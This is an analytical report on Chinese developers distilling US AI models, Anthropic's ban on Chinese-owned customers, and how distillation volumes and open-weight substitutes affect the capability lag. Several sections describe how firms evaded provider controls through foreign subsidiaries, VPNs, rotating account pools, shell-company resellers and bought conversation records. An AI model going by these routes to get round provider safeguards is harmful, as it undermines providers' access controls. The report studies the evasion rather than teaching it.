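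Anthropic put security first among its reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, so a subsidiary's work with Claude could serve the military. It also mentioned distillation and the possibility that Chinese companies would use Claude to compete with US and allied companies.

An executive put the ban's cost to Anthropic's revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). If that is right, Chinese-controlled companies had been buying a lot of access openly. However, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, told AFP, in a report carried by RTÉ, that the immediate commercial effect might be modest because the companies concerned were already choosing Chinese models.

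The rule changed less for model developers than for other customers. DeepSeek and Moonshot have their headquarters in China, so the older regional ban already covered them. A foreign subsidiary with a legitimate account could not openly distil Claude either, since US companies' terms had long forbidden customers to train competing models on their models' answers. The new rule mostly took away ordinary use, such as coding help for programmers at the big Chinese groups. Losing ordinary use could also slow a developer, but probably by less than losing a model to distil from.

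### What other US companies did

Cook called the rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company and expected people to ask whether others would follow. No other large US developer appears to have announced an ownership rule since. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had instead begun sharing information about suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum.

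Shared information helps each company recognise accounts that another has caught, but it doesn't stop a Chinese-owned firm abroad from buying from OpenAI or Google if it meets their other conditions. Anthropic's executive conceded that some business would go to competitors. As with o3, a developer that lost access to one US teacher model could look for another of similar strength.

### Who still got through

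Ten months after the rule, staff at the Chinese financial technology company Ant were reportedly using Claude through its Singapore entity, a route the rule was meant to close. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* summarises a second Financial Times report, in which people familiar with the matter said Ant had given employees corporate Claude accounts that they reached through an intranet connected to the Singapore entity. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* adds that Ant and ByteDance allegedly also used VPNs and cloud services such as Azure. Anthropic responded by expanding its detection systems and closing accounts.

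Anthropic can enforce an ownership rule only if it knows who owns its customers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a reselling service that the Chinese developer MiniMax ran through a shell company with no visible connection to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax ran the service to collect customers' exchanges for training.

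A developer can also get Claude's outputs without an account. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. This supports what Qian heard about resellers selling such records, though Anthropic does not say how many SenseTime bought.

Banning individual accounts interrupted access only briefly. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it had traced to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also seemed to carry requests from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi, which develops its own AI models.

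Two other measures worked better, and neither depends on who owns the customer. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect answers about hacking from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the results so much that Z.ai gave up and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model. Anthropic also saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Withholding a model from general sale seems to protect it far better than banning Chinese-owned companies, but it also gives up most of the revenue.

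### Anthropic's three disclosures

Anthropic published its first figures on 23 February 2026, accusing three developers of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It gave no dates for the activity. Its second set came in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren before a hearing on AI. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates the letter to 10 June, and *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) made it public two weeks later. The letter alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts. The September figures cover five developers.

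Each daily average below is the count divided by the number of days in its period, with "May to July" taken as the full 92 days.

| Disclosed | Developer | Period counted | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | not given | 13 million | – |
| | Moonshot | not given | 3.4 million | – |
| | DeepSeek | not given | 150,000 | – |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
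| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| | Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| | Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The figures in the three disclosures cannot be added together, because the June and September counts for Alibaba cover periods that overlap by 36 days. SCSP adds only the February and June figures, for a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges, and warns that they are the provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

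Anthropic is the only source for these numbers, and it has several interests in them. It competes with every company it names. In February it used the findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, and in June it asked the government for help. Osmonbekov (2026) connected the Alibaba accusation with Anthropic's share offering and the question of whether a leading developer can defend its position. The offering could also give Anthropic a reason to understate the numbers, since investors would not like to hear that rivals can copy its product.

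The attributions rest on technical records that outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic says it matched internet addresses and details of the requests, and that other companies confirmed some of the matches. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. If true, this is strong evidence of who sent the queries but weaker evidence of what they did with the answers, because that happened on computers Anthropic cannot see.

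Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times had asked Alibaba to comment on the June letter and had not received a response. They quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was a standard industry technique. Tian is not neutral either, because he used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

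US security agencies made a broader accusation of model distillation against six Chinese companies in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that Anthropic's figures do not measure how much China's AI sector as a whole relies on distillation.

### Why the counts rose

The most direct reading is that Chinese developers extracted more from Claude. They had more reason to do so because Claude had become more useful for training other models to do agent work (long tasks in which a model uses tools and acts in steps). But Anthropic also changed how it looked for distillation and what it counted.

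The two counts for Alibaba show the difficulty. At the average rate in the June letter, about 23 million exchanges took place between 1 May and 5 June. That leaves 128 million of the September count for the remaining 56 days, or 2.3 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Alibaba may have increased its use just after Anthropic accused it, or Anthropic may have rechecked its May data and found traffic it had missed, perhaps from the second pool of accounts.

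Better detection probably contributed. Anthropic strengthened its automatic filters for distillation in 2026, when it launched Fable 5. It also now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, whereas it might once have banned them one by one. Exchanges from accounts that Anthropic has banned but not traced do not count towards any developer's total.

The later counts also cover more kinds of use. DeepSeek's February total equals about four hours of its July traffic, but part of the July traffic came from DeepSeek's own customers. Anthropic says DeepSeek secretly passed some of their programming requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as its own. Moonshot did the same with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, about an eighth of its average traffic. Anthropic found that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but it is unclear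 how many it only served to customers.

Z.ai's count includes a different kind of repetition. In ten days in June, Z.ai sent Claude over three million queries, mostly to clean up text it had already extracted. A single worked solution could therefore be counted twice, once when Claude wrote it and again when Claude cleaned it up.

The ownership rule may have increased the amount of evasion recorded. Before September 2025, Anthropic could record queries from a Chinese group's Singapore office as ordinary sales. If the office kept using the API through a false account after the rule changed, its queries became evidence of evasion.

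Measuring whether the rule reduced Chinese access would require a count from before September 2025, made in the same way as the later ones. Anthropic has published no such count, and some of the undated February exchanges may predate the rule. The later figures can show only that a great deal of access remained, whether the 2026 increase was real or Anthropic had previously missed much of the traffic.

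### From exchanges to training tokens

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, converted the February counts into an amount of training data by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. This gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The institute fine-tuned its own model, Olmo 3, on 20 billion tokens.

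The same assumption gives the following for the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter:

$$28.8\text{ million}\times 10{,}000\text{ to }25{,}000 = 288\text{ to }720\text{ billion tokens}$$

That would be 14 to 36 times the size of the Olmo 3 set if Claude wrote all those tokens and Alibaba kept every one. It is doubtful that Claude wrote them all, because the text sent exceeded the text received by 58 to 1 on the relays that Team Cymru measured.

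If Alibaba's traffic had the same proportions and the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens included both input and output, Claude wrote only about 170 to 420 tokens per exchange. That would reduce the June count to between 5 and 12 billion tokens, about the size of the set on which DeepSeek fine-tuned R1. Discarding nine answers in ten would leave around a billion. Alibaba's figure is probably between these extremes, since Anthropic says Alibaba was collecting written-out reasoning, which makes answers long.

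Even the low estimates may be enough to matter. *s1* improved a model's mathematics with only 1,000 well-chosen examples. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert (writing as natolambert) puts typical fine-tuning sets at around a million prompts and says that finding good prompts is often harder than getting answers. If so, Alibaba didn't need most of its exchanges for fine-tuning. Anthropic could have stopped nine-tenths of the 151 million and still left Alibaba with 15 million. A restriction of this kind may have almost no effect on the lag until it blocks nearly all exchanges.

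Exchange counts are also a poor guide to which developer benefits. MiniMax had by far the largest count in February, but the Chinese models that took the lead on the ECI between September 2025 and January 2026 came from DeepSeek and Moonshot. MiniMax might have been further behind without Claude. Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for its next model. He also noted that training on a teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

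He doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese developers' post-training, the stage that turns a basic language model into a useful one. More and more of that stage is reinforcement learning, for which the student model has to generate its own attempts. CNAS disagrees, arguing that companies in such a competitive market would not put this much effort into distillation if it did not help them. The effort does suggest that they gain something, but resold access is so cheap that distillation would be worthwhile even if it saved a developer only a few weeks.

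Developers can also get more than training data from Claude. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used it to help build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, develop internal software and study new model designs. A few thousand such exchanges could be more useful than millions of stored answers, and converting them into tokens would not measure that value.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Within a week of Kimi K3's release on 16 July 2026, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, which means using Fable 5's outputs to train its own model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. Some researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence for the claim, and some pointed to technical innovations in K3 (Shen,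 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Fable 5 is unlikely to have contributed much to K3, given the dates. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, restrictions on it began three days later, and it returned worldwide on 1 July. Moonshot would have had about 18 days of general access before releasing K3, 15 of them after the return, to collect Fable 5's answers, train on them and test the result. Lambert also concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher model for K3, though it could help later models.

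Anthropic's September report does not support the accusation as Kratsios made it. The company had strong reason to document any copying of its best public model, but the report describes the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models. It also says that most of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, and it does not mention K3.

The narrower claim that answers from older Claude models helped to train K3 is much more plausible. All 3.4 million exchanges in the February disclosure took place more than four and a half months before K3's release. If Moonshot's later traffic was evenly spread, about 19 million more came between 1 May and 16 July, although the last of them would have arrived too late to use. By Lambert's measure, this many exchanges is ample for fine-tuning.

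Even if Moonshot used this material, it could be right that the material does not explain K3's performance. Lambert says that fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is only the start, and that a model needs much more work to reach K3's level. By contrast, Anthropic says outright that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Plus at the end of March, three weeks before the earliest activity in Anthropic's counts, so either the extraction began before the counts do or the claim refers to later versions.

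## Open-weight and Chinese models as substitute teachers

If US companies kept every Chinese developer off their APIs, those developers could still download US open-weight models, train on the outputs of Chinese models, or reuse answers they had already collected from closed US models. A student model can learn a great deal from these sources, but they trail the best closed models. For skills that the student learns by copying, losing a closed teacher should delay it by about as long as the best free teacher takes to catch up with the closed one. That is about four months on the most favourable measure and nearly eight on a stricter one.

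### Teachers that need no API account

The table lists some models that anyone can download, with two closed ones for comparison. The scores come from Epoch AI's May 2026 data, so they differ slightly from the September scores used to measure the lag. The last column gives Epoch AI's label for how open each model is.

| Model | Developer | Released | ECI | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | 25 Jul 2025 | 145.81 | open, unrestricted |
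| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5 Aug 2025 | 140.79 | open, unrestricted |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 6 Nov 2025 | 145.60 | open, restricted use |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 Dec 2025 | 146.46 | open, unrestricted |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 11 Feb 2026 | 146.62 | open, unrestricted |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 2 Apr 2026 | no score | open, restricted use |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 20 Apr 2026 | 151.60 | open, unrestricted |
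| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 Apr 2026 | 155.11 | API only |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 159.35 | API only |

The strongest open-weight models available as teachers are Chinese. When OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, it scored five points below a model that Alibaba had published 11 days earlier, so the leading Chinese developers could gain little general capability from it. Leading US open-weight models may also become scarcer. Meta built its reputation in open-weight models with Llama, but it offered Muse Spark only through an API. Still, models from US companies other than the two most restrictive seem to be useful, since Moonshot has reportedly switched to models from Google and Meta.

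Chinese developers have no shortage of open-weight models at home. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a working paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese labs publish their weights. By March 2026, outside developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

The licences mostly allow developers to use these models as teachers. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allows developers to train other models on Llama's outputs, but the name of any such model they distribute must begin with "Llama". Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission to use Llama 3.1.

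China's Commerce Ministry accuses the US of double standards because some US companies have disclosed that they distil Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The comparison leaves out that DeepSeek's licence allows distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in their terms. For a developer who wants to get round a restriction, though, the legal terms matter less than being able to use a downloaded model without being monitored or having its account closed.

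Stored answers are even harder to take back. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in the report carried by AsiaOne, that developers short of computing power like distillation because they can keep the useful answers from expensive queries and train several models on them. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has trained on US outputs, others can distil that developer's model instead, so even companies that never had access to a US API may benefit.

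Stored answers cover only the questions someone thought to ask, and they can't grade a student model's new attempts. A free model can answer new questions and grade new attempts. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used its V3 model to check some of the answers in R1's training data against known solutions. DeepSeek also had V3 compare pairs of answers for helpfulness, judging each pair four times in shuffled order, and trained a separate grading model on 66,000 of these comparisons.

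### What R1 taught smaller models

DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration of a free teacher in January 2025. It had an intermediate version of R1 write several answers to each question, kept the correct ones, and discarded reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. It then added examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks. The final set had 804,745 examples, three-quarters of them in mathematics and programming. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion, about a third less than Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 billion.

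DeepSeek used this set to fine-tune four Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. The largest Qwen student scored 72.6% on AIME and the largest Llama student 70.0%, compared with 79.8% for R1. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters went from 27% to 50% after training on 1,000 Gemini traces.

The difference means that a Chinese developer could get most of the way to R1's level in competition mathematics without querying a US model. R1 wasn't necessarily a better teacher than Gemini, since DeepSeek's student had about 800 times as many examples.

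DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size using only reinforcement learning, the method behind R1-Zero. This small model scored 47.0% on AIME, far below the distilled one. The same method had brought V3-Base, which has about 20 times as many parameters, to 77.9%.

Copying was also much cheaper. Creating the 800,000 examples took about 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed, whereas training R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours. This comparison leaves out part of DeepSeek's cost of copying, because it had to pay for a capable teacher first, but a developer who downloads R1 avoids that expense.

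### Alibaba's larger models as teachers

Alibaba has used its own larger models to teach smaller ones, though its best-documented experiment also used OpenAI's models. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DistilQwen2.5*, trained Qwen students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in two stages. In the first, teacher models expanded, rewrote, selected and checked the training examples. The teachers were Alibaba's Qwen-max for Chinese text and GPT-4 or GPT-4o for other languages.

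The second stage used only Qwen teachers, with 14 to 72 billion parameters. Here the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token as well as from finished text. If the teacher is about to write "fast" but considers "quick" almost as good, the finished sentence hides that and the probabilities show it. The training reduces the average difference between the two models' probabilities:

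$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L} D\big(p_T(\cdot\mid y_{<n},x)\;\|\;p_S(\cdot\mid y_{<n},x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_{<n}$ is the answer up to token $n$, $L$ is the answer's length, and $D$ measures how far the student's probabilities ($p_S$) are from the teacher's ($p_T$). The researchers kept only the ten most likely tokens at each step, which together accounted for almost all of the probability. Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate these probabilities, but a company can withhold them from API customers.

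The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well a model follows instructions.

| Student's parameters | Before | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.46 | 4.72 | 4.89 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.69 | 13.30 | 13.69 |
| 3 billion | 17.98 | 20.81 | 20.91 |
| 7 billion | 31.43 | 34.78 | 34.86 |

Nearly all of the gain came in the first stage, which relied partly on OpenAI's models. The second stage, which used only Chinese models, added less than half a point for every student. This is not a fair test of Qwen as a teacher, because the first stage had already made the easy gains. Without the first stage, larger Qwen teachers produced notable improvements with 10,000 to 100,000 examples. Wang and colleagues report no version that used Qwen-max in place of GPT-4o throughout, so it is unknown how much worse the students would perform without OpenAI's models.

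After the first stage, replacing a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one helped only slightly. Small students may be unable to learn much more from a stronger teacher, in which case a weaker free teacher would serve them almost as well as a closed one. This may not hold for a flagship model.

Alibaba also reports distilling a model without a US teacher. It trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own collection of database queries, and the model nearly matched the 7-billion-parameter model it was meant to replace while running 1.4 times as fast. This lowered costs but did not make Alibaba's best model more capable.

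### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including Alibaba's April 2025 paper, suggests that most of this activity has the same aim. AsiaOne reports that distillation from US models has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Researchers have US models answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems. Chinese companies have developed software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepare the results for training smaller domestic models.

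The Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use, especially in manufacturing. Its documents do not tell companies to distil American models, and a factory could follow the advice by distilling a large Qwen model into a smaller one. Official support for distillation is therefore weak evidence that the government wants companies to evade US restrictions.

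TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* describes a separate Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, in which military researchers also used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train domestic defence systems.

These documents are good evidence that distillation is widespread, but much weaker evidence about the capability lag. The lag depends on the best Chinese model, so the number of cheap factory models doesn't affect it. Losing access to US models could cause real trouble for the companies in the review without showing up in the ECI.

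A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### What a trailing teacher cannot pass on

A student model can improve by learning from a teacher no stronger than itself, provided someone filters out the wrong answers. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem four times in ten. If its developer discards the six failures and trains the model on the four successes, it may succeed more often.

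DeepSeek trained R1 partly on reasoning examples written by an intermediate version of the model. That version scored 74.0% on AIME. After DeepSeek retrained the base model on the full set of 800,000 examples, it scored 78.1%, a gain of about one problem in 30. On Aider-Polyglot, a programming test, the score rose from 25.6% to 44.8%, but DeepSeek gives some of the credit to added software-engineering data. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, the score fell from 28.2% to 24.9%.

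Filtering a teacher's answers cannot produce a solution the teacher never finds. The finished R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems on a typical single attempt and 90.0% in at least one of 64 attempts. Its successful attempts could therefore teach a student to reliably solve up to about 90% of the problems. For the remaining 10%, the developer would need a stronger teacher, human solutions, or further reinforcement learning that happened to find solutions.

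A free teacher model that trails the frontier has the same limitation on a larger scale. It can spread existing skills to weaker Chinese developers and make the leaders' skills more reliable, but it can supply few correct answers to problems that only the newest closed models can solve. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who trained models on o1's answers warned, as quoted by Reuters, that developers who rely too much on distillation may come to depend on other companies' breakthroughs.

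### How much lag a lost teacher could add

Suppose a closed US model gains a new skill in January and the best open-weight model gains it in May. A Chinese developer needs three months to collect a model's answers and train on them. The developer gets the skill in April if it has access to the closed model, but in August, four months later, if it has to wait for the open-weight one.

If the developer could have produced the skill by reinforcement learning in June, it would lose only two months. If it could have done so by March, it would lose nothing. In general,

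$$\text{added lag}=\min(F,R)-\min(C,R)\;\le\;F-C$$

where $C$, $F$ and $R$ are the dates on which the developer would have the skill by copying the closed model, by copying the free one, and by reinforcement learning. The difference $F-C$ is the time the free teacher takes to catch up with the closed one. It sets an upper limit on the loss.

The four-month lag is Epoch AI's average for open-weight models since January 2026. This backward-looking figure is too short for the calculation, which needs the time it would take to close the gap. At their recent pace of 12.6 points a year, Chinese models would need 7.6 months to close the average gap of eight points and about a year to close the larger gap that Claude Fable 5.2 opened.

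The limit also varies by skill. A developer who wants a model that builds web pages, Kimi K3's strongest skill, loses almost nothing by switching to K3 as a teacher. The loss is larger for hacking. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei has a stake in the issue, but K3's later results on software exploits also showed a large gap.

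The calculation ignores the fact that a developer has to run a free teacher on its own chips. Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba cited 28.8 million exchanges. Generating that many answers at the rate DeepSeek reported would take about 180,000 chip-hours, more than the 147,000 DeepSeek used for R1 and its training data. The 512 chips DeepSeek used could still finish in about two weeks, so a company of Alibaba's size could probably spare the chips, although long agent tasks would need more chip time.

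The weakest assumption is that free teachers would keep improving at the same pace, because the best ones come from the same Chinese developers that the restrictions are meant to slow. If answers from older Claude models helped train Kimi K3, which seems plausible, cutting off access would also weaken the next free teacher, and the loss would grow with each generation.

If, for example, a quarter of the Chinese models' 12.6 points a year depends on US outputs, losing those outputs would slow the pace to about 9.5 points a year. After one year, Chinese models would be 3.2 points lower than otherwise, which is 2.7 months of added lag at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. After two years, they would be 6.3 points lower, or 5.4 months, and the added lag would keep growing. Open-weight models from US companies would reduce this lag, since Chinese developers can use them without API access,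 but only if those companies kept publishing strong ones.

It is unknown how much Chinese progress depends on US model outputs. Reinforcement learning can replace some of these outputs, but it needs practice tasks, and CNAS notes that China's industry for supplying such tasks and expert-written data is relatively undeveloped. Chinese developers might therefore find it harder to replace a teacher model they have lost access to than R1-Zero's success in mathematics suggests.

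ByteDance is a rough test of whether avoiding distillation slows a developer down. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). No ByteDance model was the best Chinese one on any of the dates used to compare the lag before and after each restriction, which is consistent with the ban having slowed the company. But most Chinese developers that did not ban distillation never led on those dates either, and ByteDance's research priorities could explain its position just as well.

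## Delayed Chinese flagship models in late 2026

On 26 November 2026, Reuters reported that Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was late. One anonymous source partly blamed US companies' safeguards against distillation. This is the most direct evidence so far that restricting access slows Chinese developers, but by the source's dates the delay was two months at most. The longer delays that Reuters' sources expect, into 2027, depend mainly on a separate US rule about computing power.

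### What tightened during 2026

In September the US government backed the companies' complaints. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said that DeepSeek ran such campaigns to train V3 and R1, which Microsoft's researchers had only suspected.

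The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say it significantly shortens development, but they don't say by how many months. If they are right, losing access to US models should badly slow all six. The agencies may have intelligence that outsiders lack, but they also serve a government that is competing with China over AI. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China dismissed the claims shortly before planned talks.

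The advisory describes the distillers' methods and recommends countermeasures, but does not oblige anyone to act. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies spread their queries over many providers, switch routes automatically when a US company blocks one, and buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. They also check the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures, which makes most sense if US companies sometimes deliberately return worse answers.

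OpenAI and Anthropic say that they look for accounts whose queries resemble data collection, and that they trace groups of accounts to a single organisation. Both also report that their models' output became much harder to harvest this autumn.

But OpenAI's big improvement in protecting hidden reasoning came with GPT-6.2 Astra, only nine days before the Reuters report, which was too late to explain why GLM-5.5, due the same month, was behind schedule. If safeguards slowed GLM-5.5, they were mostly earlier ones. That is plausible because, according to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5's safeguards had already led Z.ai to turn to other US models before it released GLM-5.3.

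### What Reuters' sources said

| Claim | Source | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and missed the date | two people | the model was not out by 26 November |
| Safeguards against distillation are part of the reason | one of the two | nothing |
| The computing rule could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later | the same person | nothing yet |
| Safeguards slowed Moonshot, which began distilling Google and Meta models | one person | nothing |
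| Losing all overseas computing would stretch the gap between Moonshot's flagships from six months to a year or more | unnamed people | nothing yet |

Several outlets carried these claims, but they all got them from Reuters, so the number of articles adds nothing to the evidence. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that every figure comes from insiders.

The missed date is the best-supported claim. It has two sources, and many people at a company, along with some of its suppliers and investors, would know a planned release date. The reason for a delay is harder to know, because a source would need to have seen what the training team was waiting for, and even then "partly" is a judgement. Reuters describes both people only as familiar with the matter, so it is unclear whether either knew enough to make that judgement.

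Their interests are also unclear. An employee might rather blame US companies than admit to engineering trouble, and a supporter of tighter controls would want to show that the controls work. But anyone at Z.ai who says that safeguards caused a delay also admits that the company was distilling, two months after US agencies accused it of doing so. People seldom invent such admissions about their own employer, so the claim is somewhat more believable if the source was an insider.

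The size of GLM-5.5's training run could easily have delayed the model even if Z.ai had unlimited access to Claude. According to The Business Times, GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on. If both models use the same share of their parameters for each token and train on the same amount of text, GLM-5.5 needs about four times as much computing power to train.

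The claim about Moonshot is vaguer. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites one person familiar with the company, who said the safeguards had slowed its work. The article doesn't give a figure for the slowdown or identify a Moonshot model that missed a release date. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The source also said that Google's and Meta's latest releases were attractive substitutes. 自由時報's *OpenAI、Anthropic反蒸餾奏效 中國Kimi遭爆轉向Google、Meta模型* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, says that Moonshot found it gradually harder to get training data from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Distilling Google's models may not be entirely new either, since the September advisory already listed Gemini among the models that Chinese companies had distilled.

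If Moonshot really did switch, the safeguards worked at the two companies that had them, but Moonshot turned to two others. How much the switch set Moonshot back depends on how good the new teacher models are. In Epoch AI's May data, Meta's Muse Spark scored 4.2 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which equals about three and a half months of progress at the US frontier's pace. The newer releases that attracted Moonshot may be closer to the frontier, and a teacher can be better at some skills than its overall score suggests. Switching also takes some time, because Moonshot would have to set up new accounts and test which prompts produce useful answers.

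Reuters concludes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts "have slowed Chinese AI development". Its evidence is one person's view of Z.ai and one person's view of Moonshot. Even if both views are right, DeepSeek and Alibaba could still be progressing normally.

### The November rule on overseas computing

Chinese companies have been able to use US chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad. This was legal under US export controls. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power remotely, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley.

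Moonshot depends on Nvidia chips abroad, which were decisive in developing Kimi K3, according to a report by The Information that Cornelißen cites. Alibaba has also used Nvidia chips in Malaysia, according to The Business Times. Z.ai has an alternative in its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips and is partly switched on.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts these overseas data-centre rentals. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, said the aim was to stop companies from using third-country data centres to get round existing limits on US technology. The rule requires a licence to ship or transfer advanced US chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries, but it does not ban the rentals outright.

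The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the threshold works out at

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979\times 8}\approx 758\ \text{chips}$$

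Cornelißen gives a rounded figure of 750 H100s, equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. That is a small number for training a flagship model. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would take about seven and a half months to do the 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations used to train Kimi K2.5, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.5 are likely to need more.

A Chinese developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one training run between several sites, because data centres networked to work as a single unit count together. It could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators for smaller jobs, such as writing practice problems or generating candidate answers. These jobs can be divided because each answer is independent of the others.

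Moonshot has reportedly stepped up efforts to rent capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Renting there would not avoid the rule, because it applies worldwide. It also covers chips already abroad that are switched from a permitted use to serving Chinese customers above the threshold.

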